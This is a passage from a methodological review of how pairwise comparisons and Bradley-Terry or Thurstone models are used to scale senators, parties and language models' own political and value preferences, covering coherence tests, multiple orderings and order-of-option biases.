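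The scores correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the two parties don't overlap on DW-NOMINATE and the prompt included each senator's party. Party labels alone could have produced a high correlation. Within the parties, where the labels can't help, the correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Squared, these figures mean that the two scales share about 70% of their variation for Democrats and 42% for Republicans.

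A senator's rank differed by about eight places on average between the two scales, and nine of the ten largest differences were for Republicans. Mitch McConnell was the 38th most conservative senator by votes but the 2nd according to ChatGPT. Lindsey Graham moved from 45th to 11th and Chuck Grassley from 48th to 8th. Wu and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to the senators' public stances on Trump, his policies and his nominees.

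ChatGPT also put Bernie Sanders at the liberal end, while DW-NOMINATE places him closer to the centre because he sometimes votes against the Democrats. ChatGPT's placement seems better here, since a standard roll-call model can easily score a legislator who rebels from the left as a moderate. ChatGPT also rated Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposes abortion, as more conservative than Susan Collins, a Republican who supports abortion rights.

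The activists had made similar judgments in the 2021 survey, and ChatGPT's scores correlated with theirs at 0.941. Wu and colleagues then predicted the activists' scores from both ChatGPT's scores and DW-NOMINATE. Dropping DW-NOMINATE made no significant difference, but dropping ChatGPT's scores made the prediction clearly worse. ChatGPT's scale was therefore close to a measure of reputation, as one would expect from a model trained on news stories, commentary and Wikipedia.

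#### Knowledge or memory of published scores

DW-NOMINATE scores are widely available online, and ChatGPT could describe the scale when asked, so it might simply have repeated the scores. Wu and colleagues' two single-issue scales are better evidence against this than the disagreements above. Political scientists had no scale of senators' positions on gun control, partly because most Congresses hold no votes on it. Wu and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT which of two senators was more likely to support gun control.

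The order changed in sensible ways. Sanders, from a state with a strong hunting tradition, dropped to the middle of the Democrats, and Toomey, who had backed background checks, became the Republican most favourable to gun control. Among Republicans, the new scores explained about 21% of the variation in grades from the National Rifle Association, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. (Those grades could also have been in the training data.)

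A later vote avoids that problem. In June 2022 the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun bill, with 15 Republican votes. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included those votes. ChatGPT's gun-control scores still helped predict which Republicans voted yes, even after Wu and colleagues controlled for DW-NOMINATE. The test covers only 45 senators, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is hard to explain unless ChatGPT had picked up something real about these senators' views.

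Repeating all the comparisons gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of at least 0.993 between any two runs on each of the three scales (the third was on abortion). Wu and colleagues don't report reversing the order of the two names. If ChatGPT tended to pick whichever senator was named first, the repeats would have reproduced that tendency.

#### Agencies and parties

After the mass layoffs of 2025, experts could no longer judge federal agencies without knowing which ones the government had cut. The 2025 study of agencies mentioned earlier applied the method with language models to reconstruct how liberal each agency had seemed beforehand, and the scores agreed with expert ratings collected before the layoffs.

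Di Leo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, asked a language model which of two European parties was further to the right, and compared the resulting scale with expert surveys, voter surveys and the coding of party manifestos. According to the summary by Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, the scale followed the expert surveys closely and agreed least with the manifestos. This resembles the Senate result in that the scale was closest to the views of informed observers.

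### Comparisons and direct scores

Whether language models need comparisons as much as people do is a separate question. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* tested five open models on three sets of political texts that people had already compared in pairs. Two sets came from Carlson and Montgomery, and the third contained statements from congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding. Each model either chose between two texts or scored a single text from 1 to 9.

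The plain direct scores were poor because the models mostly used a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, corrects for this. If a model gives a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 8, the text scores 6.8. With this correction and five worked examples in the prompt, direct scoring ranked the texts about as well as pairwise comparison, or better. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rank correlation with the human scores on advertisements was 0.92 for direct scoring and 0.87 for pairwise comparison. The corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.84 on fear of immigration, and 0.66 and 0.56 on grandstanding.

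Pairwise comparison was often more accurate than direct scoring on distances. In the same tests, Llama 3.3 70B's typical error on fear of immigration was 0.15 with comparisons and 0.28 with direct scores, and on grandstanding it was 0.20 with comparisons and 0.30 with direct scores. Some of this advantage may come from the benchmark, since the human scores were also computed with the Bradley-Terry model used for the comparisons.

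The human benchmark scores were also sometimes wrong. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, re-examined a sample of the immigration texts on which the models' scores and the human scores disagreed strongly, and they sided with the language model in the vast majority of cases. A correlation below 1 can therefore partly reflect mistakes by the human judges.

Unlike these three scales, the one Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* runs from left to right. They had 22 models score 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, from 0 (left) to 100 (right). They then recruited 936 people to compare 934 pairs drawn from 100 arguments that human annotators had unanimously called political. Some people said which argument was more left-wing and others which was more right-wing, and the two versions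 of the question gave very similar rankings (alpha = 0.889).

The individual models' rankings agreed with the human ranking at between 0.52 and 0.80, so even the best was below the agreement between the two groups of people. The paper's headline figure of 0.86 is the best model's result on only the pairs where both the people and a group of 12 models were confident. A higher figure is not surprising, because this filter removes the pairs on which people disagreed. But when Robinson and colleagues pooled the scores of those 12 models, agreement fell from 0.80 on all pairs to 0.69 on the confident ones.

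Models that scored each argument separately recovered much of the order that people produced by comparing arguments. Pairwise comparison therefore seems to be one of several good methods for scaling texts.

### Order without levels

Pairwise comparison has a clearer advantage when a model judges a party by name, relying on what it learned in training, than when it judges a text it has been given. Attia and Chudziak tested this with the Manifesto Project, a database in which trained coders split each party's election manifesto into short statements and assign each statement to a policy category. The database reports the share of the manifesto in each category, which measures how much a party wrote about an issue but not which side it took.

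The test covered four parties in Japan and four in South Korea, and ten policy categories such as welfare, the military and environmental protection. Attia and Chudziak divided the shares into four levels, with cut-offs at 1%, 5% and 10% of the manifesto. They asked seven models two kinds of question. In the first, the model rated an issue as a core priority, a moderate focus, a minor mention or not really addressed by a single party. In the second, it chose which of a country's four parties put the most emphasis on the issue and which put the least. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't use one answer to produce another.

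Attia and Chudziak dropped one category, "Economic Goals", from the main results. Coders use it only for general statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it, and the models confidently got this wrong. The results for the other nine categories are below, with the best possible score from always giving the same answer.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
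|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models were much better than a fixed guess at naming the top party, but worse than a fixed answer at placing a single party. On the six issues where the parties clearly differed, the models named the top party correctly 69.6% of the time. On the three issues where all four parties stood at the same level, the models' success was indistinguishable from chance, as expected when there is almost no difference to detect.

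Most of the placement errors were overestimates. The coded data put 33.7% of the cases in the top two levels, but the models put 72.2% of them there. A model that exaggerates every party's emphasis by a similar amount still gets the order right. Attia and Chudziak checked this by ranking the parties according to the models' single-party answers. Those answers put one party on top in 36 cases, and it was the correct party in 52.8% of them. The direct comparison was correct 60.0% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the single-party answers contained much of the same information about order, but their levels were wrong.

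Attia and Chudziak think the models never learned the levels. Articles often describe one party as caring more about welfare than its rivals, but they rarely give the percentage of its manifesto that deals with welfare. When the prompt included the correct levels, the models placed the parties correctly 95.6% of the time, so they could at least use the four labels. This is a weak test, since the answer was in the prompt. Alternatively, the models may have roughly known how much a party wrote about an issue but put the boundary between "minor" and "moderate" somewhere other than at 5%. Attia and Chudziak accept that their data can't rule this out. A comparison is safer under either explanation, because it requires neither a known quantity nor an agreed boundary.

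The average may also understate how well some models judge levels. Claude Sonnet declined to answer 39 of its 72 single-party questions, and these refusals counted as failures. Of the 33 it answered, it got 15 exactly right and missed 16 by only one level. This is a small sample, and the questions it answered may have been the easier ones.

These findings are consistent with the earlier work on senators. O'Hagan and Schein's direct ratings of senators correlated highly with established scales, but a correlation doesn't change if every rating is too high by the same amount. The studies of parties and senators also differ from a pairwise left-right scale of policies. Attia and Chudziak asked models to pick from four parties, fitted no Bradley-Terry model, and studied emphasis in two countries.

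The regression described earlier, which finds a chooser's ideal point from the positions of the options, needs the distances between options as well as their order. When the question is which option is further left, the distances between Bradley-Terry scores show how reliably the judge can tell the options apart. Any competent judge will always say that a top tax rate of 41% is further left than one of 40%, so the estimated gap between them will be as large as the method can produce, although the political difference is tiny. A researcher who uses a language model to place policies would do better to trust the order and get the distances from another source, such as legislators' votes.

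### From judging others to measuring the judge

The method has placed senators, agencies and parties in a sensible order, but it may not measure a model's own politics as well, even though the form of the questions and the statistics are the same. ChatGPT's answers about which policies it prefers may be less trustworthy than its answers about senators, even if the latter produce a valid scale.

Some of the evidence does carry over. It shows that language models can answer thousands of two-option questions, that their answers can be consistent enough to scale, and that the Bradley-Terry model can recover a known order from those answers.

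Even a perfect scale of senators built from a model's answers doesn't show the model's own position, because a good judge's answers don't depend on where the judge stands. Suppose two language models both place one senator at −6 on a left-right scale and another at 1, but one model's own ideal point is −5 and the other's is 5. When asked which senator is more liberal, both pick the senator at −6, and over many such questions they produce the same scores. They give different answers when asked which senator they would vote for, because the model at −5 is closer to the first senator and the model at 5 is closer to the second.

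Breunig and Guinaudeau's safeguards follow the same logic. They are meant to remove the influence of the judges' politics, and the scale is better the more they succeed. A study of a chatbot's own position instead tries to measure that influence.

A language model's mistakes in placing senators could in principle reflect its own political position, but they are hard to interpret. If a model consistently placed moderate Democrats further right than other evidence does, it might lean left itself, or its training data might contain more criticism of those senators from progressives than from conservatives. The researcher would also need an independent scale accurate enough to show that the placements were mistakes, and the gap between DW-NOMINATE and the activists shows how hard it is to agree on one. Ranking tests would miss the simplest kind of slant, because a model that placed every senator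 three points too far right would still rank them correctly.

Language models may also answer less consistently when asked about their own policy preferences than when asked to compare legislators. Many articles describe Sanders as more liberal than Manchin, so a model can draw on a well-documented fact. It has no comparable record of whether it prefers a carbon tax to abolishing the death penalty. Mahajan and colleagues found that models often avoid ranking one value above another when the prompt allows it.

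The two tasks also differ in whether the question names the dimension being measured. Wu and colleagues named it by asking who was more liberal, and the order of the senators changed when they asked about guns instead. A researcher who asks a chatbot which of two policies it prefers names no dimension. The chatbot might choose for reasons unrelated to left and right, and a Bradley-Terry model would still return a score for every policy.

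## Tests of whether a model's choices fit a single scale

Researchers can use the choices themselves to check whether a single scale fits, because such a scale restricts how a chooser can answer questions about any three options.

### What a single scale implies

Suppose a language model picks a carbon tax over a higher minimum wage 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and the higher minimum wage over a border wall 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply because the differences between scores add, so the model must pick the carbon tax over the wall with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This rule has to hold for every set of three options.

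Strong stochastic transitivity is a looser condition. It requires the carbon tax to beat the wall at least 80% of the time, the higher of the other two figures. The loosest condition requires the carbon tax to win only at least half the time. If it wins less often, the three preferences form a cycle and no ranking of the policies fits them.

| How often the carbon tax beats the wall | No cycle | Strong stochastic transitivity | Product rule |
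|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | passes | passes | passes |
| 95% | passes | passes | fails |
| 70% | passes | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

At 70%, the choices still put the policies in a clear order, with the carbon tax first and the wall last, but the distances between the scores are no longer reliable.

Thurstone's model implies strong stochastic transitivity if all options have the same variance. Mazeika and colleagues gave each option its own variance, and their version rules out only cycles. For example, a vague proposal V might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while two precise proposals, P and Q, have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. V would then beat P 63% of the time and P would beat Q 99% of the time, but V would beat Q only 75% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 99%.

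Researchers also have to allow for cycles that arise by chance. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three policies produces a cycle one time in four, so a language model that barely distinguishes between some policies will produce many cycles without having contradictory preferences.

### Coherence in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models released in 2023 and 2024 on choices between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked most questions ten times at temperature 1.0 and combined the answers from both orders of the options to get the percentage of answers that chose each option in a pair.

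Five hundred options form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used earlier answers to choose which pairs to ask about next. They first compared every option with the same number of randomly chosen others and fitted Thurstone's model. Then they looked for pairs whose options had similar estimated means and few comparisons so far, asked about some of those, and fitted the model again. After several rounds, the scores predicted the language models' choices better than scores fitted to the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

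Larger models produced fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three options formed a cycle. The fitted scores also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores stayed highly correlated when the questions were in other languages, were worded differently or contained typos.

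This is good evidence of reliability, but some of the coherence was easy to achieve because some options were very different, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike. Pairs like that rarely produce cycles, even if a model's values aren't finely balanced. Policy proposals are probably closer together on the scale. With 150 proposals, there are 551,300 sets of three, so a cycle rate of 1% would mean about 5,500 cycles.

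The accuracy figure depends only on the order of the options, because a prediction is correct if the predicted winner is the option that the language model chose more often. Choices like those in the 95% and 70% rows of the table could therefore get a perfect accuracy score while breaking the product rule.

### Simulated politicians as reference points

The tested models clustered together in the political part of the study. Mazeika and colleagues separately found that larger models' scores for the 500 events were increasingly alike, so the similarity between models is probably real. However, they had to rely on the simulated politicians to place the cluster on the left.

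They simulated each politician by adding a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" to the questions and having Llama 3.3 70B answer. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The pattern is plausible, but it shows only that Llama gives different politicians different preferences.

An outside benchmark has to come from a source that doesn't share the tested models' errors, such as legislators' votes or a survey. Llama 3.3 was trained on much the same kind of text as the other models and was one of the models the study tested. If it overstates how conservative Republicans are, every tested model will look further from the Republicans than it really is.

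Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had language models imitate real people who had answered the same questions, so they could compare the models' choices with those people's answers. In Chile, the models made the same choice as the person they were imitating only 51% to 57% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Agreement was higher in France, at 65% to 69%. The simulated people's positions also varied much less than the real people's, with at most 10.5% of the variance in the main comparisons and only 0.4% in one Chilean test.

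Qwen3-32B got the political divisions in Chile backwards when the prompts gave each person's place on a left-right scale as a bare number. For each proposal, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared the gap between left-wing and right-wing support among real people with the same gap among the people played by the model. The two correlated at −0.44. The model had probably misread the numbers, because the correlation rose to +0.41 when they labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right".

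Yet a two-dimensional statistical model correctly predicted 76% to 83% of the choices that three language models made when playing the Chileans, so good fit doesn't show that an imitation is accurate. Famous politicians may be easier to imitate than anonymous survey respondents, because much more text describes their views, but a researcher would have to check the imitations against the politicians' votes.

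#### The 2026 version

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the political test on newer models. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original study. The team used 136 policy proposals and the existing scores of 38 simulated politicians and parties. They kept the main axis, which captured 76.6% of the variance among these reference points, fixed and placed the new models on it. Negative scores are on the Democratic side.

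| Model or simulated politician | Position |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −11.6 |
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Tulsi Gabbard | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |
| Donald Trump | +9.7 |
| Ted Cruz | +10.6 |

These models span 11 points, so they no longer form one tight group on the left. The order seems more trustworthy than the distances. Phan and colleagues list positions for 11 politicians, and all but Gabbard fall into two narrow bands, one for each party. Romney, who voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials, is only 0.2 points from him. The axis seems to measure mainly party, and there is almost nothing in the middle to show what a score of −5 or +3 means.

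Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes declined to choose, and Phan and colleagues counted each refusal as a 50–50 answer. This makes a model look less decisive, which can move it towards the middle of an axis like this one, so some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 may come from counting refusals this way. The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always refused when two proposals had similar scores.

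The study also offers slight evidence that the axis measures more than a habit of answering multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write about left-wing and right-wing topics in the same way. The training didn't target its policy choices, but its position on the axis moved from −8.1 to −5.0. This could mean that its writing and its choices have a common source, or that the training made it less decisive.

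### Coherence in newer models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on policy choices. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains. One domain covered concrete policy proposals, and in the other three the models chose whose lives to save. The fitted scores predicted 88.9% to 95.8% of the held-out policy choices, depending on the model. The average was 92.1%, slightly lower than in the other three domains. The models also passed checks for transitivity. These results show that newer models rank policies in a fairly consistent order.

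*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) found similar coherence in GPT-5.1. Autenrieth asked the model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. Of a random sample of sets of three scenarios, 99.78% had no cycle. The fitted scores matched 92.79% of the choices. Many pairs were easy because a third of the scenarios followed a principle of good teaching, a third were neutral and a third went against the principle.

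Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting scores to a fixed set of options is too easy a test. If a chooser prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Language models compared each of the seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome got better.

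The three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed in 25% to 54% of comparisons when they answered without reasoning first, and in 58% to 74% when they reasoned. The middle size did best in both conditions, which is evidence against coherence simply growing with model size. A single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the models mostly chose at random. They show that a model can rank some outcomes consistently and still respond inconsistently when the outcomes change slightly.

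A political version of this test would need a different rule, because a chooser whose ideal point is in the middle won't always prefer the stronger policy. The researcher could pair each of seven tax rates with the same set of other policies and check whether the chance of being chosen rises to a single peak and then falls as the rate increases. A single peak would be evidence of an ideal point, but an absence of cycles would not, because a chooser that prefers both extremes to the middle can also rank the options consistently.

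#### Why a low cycle rate can coexist with many failures

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reached a more negative conclusion than Mazeika and colleagues. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty or physical harm. They recorded the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers.

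Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers were free of cycles. In just eight of those 36, the model also followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.

These results are closer to a 1% cycle rate than they seem. Seven options contain 35 triples, and a cycle in any one of them makes the whole set of answers fail. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of the sets of answers would fail. Coin tosses would give a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time. The models' moral choices therefore had a lot of structure, though often not enough for a full ranking.

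Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can create a ranking. When they averaged each model's answers over all its question sets, four of the five models had consistent, nearly identical rankings. The averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from the same model's individual sets. Because they averaged over different examples of each violation as well as both presentation orders, the risk of creating a ranking was greater than when averaging repeated answers about the same two policies. Their method is closest to combining many proposals into one "immigration" or "welfare" option.

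### One ordering or several

A language model can also give inconsistent answers by switching between rankings that are each consistent. Suppose it compares three policies using the ranking A > B > C for a third of its answers, B > C > A for another third, and C > A > B for the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, so the combined answers form a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the choices of seven open-weight models fit a single scale. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each question came in four wordings, with the two items in both orders.

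Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering plus random noise could explain the answers. They calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that turned the difference between two items' averages into the probability that one would be chosen over the other. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell, so the test didn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve to see how often chance alone would violate strong stochastic transitivity as badly as the real answers did.

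The real answers deviated from a single scale by more than chance could explain in nearly every case. Analysing each combination of wording and order separately gave the same result, so mixing different prompts did not cause the deviations. Deviations from the product rule were also larger in the real answers than in the simulations.

However, the violations were mostly modest. With wording and order fixed, they typically exceeded the simulated ones by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points. The largest excess was about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice task, and the smallest was close to zero, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A single scale can therefore be a useful approximation even when a model's choices don't fit it exactly.

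The test also assumes that every item has the same amount of random variation. Proposal V in the earlier example breaks strong stochastic transitivity even though V, P and Q fall in a single order. The result is therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model and the equal-variance version of Thurstone's model, but it doesn't rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

#### The mixture model

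Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five orderings:

P(*i* beats *j*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π<sub>k</sub>* [ *α<sub>k</sub>*/2 + (1 − *α<sub>k</sub>*) · *e*<sup>*s<sub>ik</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s<sub>ik</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*s<sub>jk</sub>*</sup>) ]

Here *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers that follow ordering *k*, and *s<sub>ik</sub>* is item *i*'s score in that ordering. With probability *α<sub>k</sub>*, the language model picks either item with equal chance, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model. Chawla and colleagues counted the orderings by giving less weight to those with small shares. Two equally common orderings count as 2, and one dominant ordering with a rare second one counts as slightly more than 1.

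The number of orderings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. The higher figures are uncertain because the mixture model can't find more than five orderings, and in tests on artificial data it recovered five less accurately than smaller numbers. The mixture usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, and it improved predictions most on the sacrifice and half-life tasks.

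Several orderings can't explain all the excess violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the count of orderings was 1.00, yet the first test found too many violations. Errors on particular pairs or unequal variation between items could explain those cases.

Several orderings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values, since they appeared even for city populations, where there is a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B was presumably confused about Denver, which two of its orderings placed third among the 50 cities and its most common one placed 41st.

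Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea more strictly. For any mixture of consistent rankings, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

Choices can fail this condition without containing a cycle. If a model always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time, the left side is 1.5. Choices can also form a cycle and still fit a mixture, as when the model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 40% of the time. Choices among seven options must meet further conditions of this kind, and only 13 of the 60 sets of moral choices met them all.

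This conflicts with the idea that language models generally switch between consistent rankings, but the two studies used different standards. Wasson and colleagues checked the exact probabilities for one set of questions at a time, and even a small deviation counted as a failure. Chawla and colleagues combined answers from many prompts and tested which statistical model best predicted new comparisons. A mixture of rankings could summarize a language model's answers across prompts well without describing its answers to any single prompt.

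#### How far the results apply to politics

None of Chawla and colleagues' tasks is political, and the models they tested are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Even on the sacrifice task, which is probably the closest to politics, the number of orderings varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B had one and DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five. It is therefore unsafe to assume that political choices need several orderings, or that they need only one.

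Zhou and Ackerman's high accuracy on policies doesn't settle whether the choices fit a single scale, because a scale can predict the winners correctly even when the choices violate the product rule by a large margin. Shared variation within a political topic could also look like several orderings. For example, two immigration proposals may become more or less attractive together, depending on how the prompt brings up immigration. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such shared variation from separate orderings.

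The test needs only repeated forced choices, so a researcher could run it on policy proposals without changing it. The result would affect how to interpret a model's measured political position. Suppose a model used a left-wing ordering for half its answers and the reverse ordering for the other half. It would choose each proposal over any other half the time, so all the scores would be equal. The model would look indifferent even though each user would get a partisan answer.

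### Coherent choices without a political position

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scale is political. If a program always picked the proposal with fewer words, its choices would contain no cycles, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and be the same every time. If a language model tended to pick cautiously worded proposals, and the left-wing proposals in the option pool were more cautiously worded, the model would seem to lean left.

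One test is to measure how much of the variation in a model's scores is explained by the proposals' political positions. Phan and colleagues report that their main axis explains 76.6% of the differences among simulated politicians, but this doesn't show how much it explains for a chatbot, whose preferences could vary mostly in other directions. Two chatbots could both be at −8 on the axis and still disagree about many proposals.

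A left-right score can also be an average of opposing positions, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' results, and a good fit doesn't rule this out. A language model with an ideal point of −2 on climate policy and +2 on policing could rank a radical climate plan first and a tough policing plan second without inconsistency. With equal numbers of proposals on each issue, its average position would be 0. Separate scores for each issue would reveal the opposing positions, and a comparison with voters could show whether such combinations are unusual.

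The scores may also fail to predict what a model does outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they tested named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. This is some evidence that the scores predict ordinary answers, but those questions still asked the model to choose something.

Zhou and Ackerman used a task that did not require models to choose between outcomes. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three other language models, which were not told the outcome, then judged the work.

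Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't tied, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, since work done under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. A person might also translate a text equally well for a cause they like and one they don't, so the result counts more against the idea that preferences motivate models than against the idea that models have a political position. It still provides no evidence that a model's forced choices between policies predict how it will write about them.

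## Experiments on the order of the options

Researchers who test coherence usually combine the answers from both orders before they fit a scale, which hides how often the order decided the answer. Suppose a language model replies "A" whether the carbon tax or the border wall comes first. The combined result is a tie, which could mean the model has no preference or that its preference is too weak to overcome a tendency to answer "A".

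### Position and label

The top option is usually also labelled "A", so a model that keeps answering "A" may be biased towards the position, the label or both. Swapping the two policies can't separate these explanations, because the policy that moves to the top also gets the label "A".

To separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter, a researcher needs four versions of each question. Each policy appears in each position under each letter, so two of the versions list option B above option A. Suppose the top position adds *p* to a policy's log-odds and the bottom position subtracts *p*, while the letter "A" adds *l* and "B" subtracts *l*. With the usual two versions, the researcher can measure only the sum *p* + *l*. If *p* is 1 and *l* is −1, swapping the policies changes nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model has neither bias.

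The evidence is mixed on whether the letters or the order of the options causes more bias. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which Zheng and colleagues removed the letters from multiple-choice knowledge questions. This lowered an index of bias from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon 7B, so the letters accounted for most of the bias in the first model and about half in the second. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers newer models, found order effects in some of them but no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict.

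Mazeika and colleagues replaced "A" and "B" with other pairs of labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores obtained with different labels were highly correlated. This suggests that the choice of labels had little effect on the scores, but the models may still have had a label bias, since averaging over both orders would cancel most of it.

Only the sum of the label bias and the position bias usually matters for estimating a political position, because showing every pair in both orders cancels them together. The distinction matters when a researcher tries to improve the prompt, because removing the letters can reduce label bias but not position bias. Chawla and colleagues avoided the problem by randomizing the order and giving the items random identifiers.

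### Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model

An order term *d* measures how much an option gains from coming first. If the first option is *i*, the log-odds of choosing it over *j* become

log ( P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ) = *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* + *d*

If *j* comes first, the model subtracts *d* instead. A negative *d* means the chooser favours the second option. When the first option is always "A", *d* includes any label bias.

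Suppose a language model's true log-odds of picking the carbon tax over the border wall are 0.4. Without an order effect, it would pick the carbon tax 59.9% of the time.

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the carbon tax when it comes first | 59.9% | 80.2% | 96.8% |
| Picks the carbon tax when it comes second | 59.9% | 35.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of the two orders | 59.9% | 57.8% | 51.8% |
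| Log-odds implied by the average | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

With counterbalancing, the bias no longer favors either option, and the carbon tax stays ahead in every column. But counterbalancing also shrinks the measured preference, which almost disappears at *d* = 3.

Larger preferences shrink proportionally less. If the true log-odds are 4 and *d* is 3, the average implies log-odds of 1.86, a little under half the true value, whereas true log-odds of 0.4 shrink to less than a fifth of their value. If all gaps shrank by the same factor, the language model would only look less decisive, and its ideal point would stay the same. Uneven shrinkage changes the shape of the score curve, so it can also move the ideal point.

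If the bias is constant, fitting *d* together with the scores avoids the shrinkage, and so does averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example with *d* = 1, the log-odds are 1.4 in one order and −0.6 in the other, which average to 0.4. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* averages the probabilities, as most studies do, so its scores could be somewhat shrunk.

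At temperature zero, a model that follows this formula picks the first option in both orders if the gap between the scores is smaller than *d*. If the gap is larger, it picks the higher-scoring option both times. The researcher sees only ties and consistent wins, which contain little information about the size of the preference or the bias.

Some biases remain however the order of the options is handled. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) lists alphabetical order among the biases in subjective comparisons. An option that comes earlier in the alphabet keeps that advantage whether it is shown first or second. Similarly, if coming first helps the border wall more than it helps the carbon tax, comparing the two orders can't separate that difference from a real preference.

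#### Recent estimates

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) fitted an order term to choices between hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave each language model 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view and other features, then repeated the questions with the rooms swapped. In the original order, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first room by 1.98 in log-odds and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.42. With either figure, the model would pick the first of two identical rooms about nine times in ten.

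An order term of the same size can matter much more for one model than for another. Gemini's choices depended strongly on price, and Llama's much less. Dividing each model's order term by its sensitivity to price gives the term's value in money. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, and being listed first made up for a price difference of about HK$960 for Llama but only about HK$100 for Gemini. In a political test, researchers likewise need to compare the order term with the typical gap between policies.

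Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, so its choices contained no information about the rooms at all.

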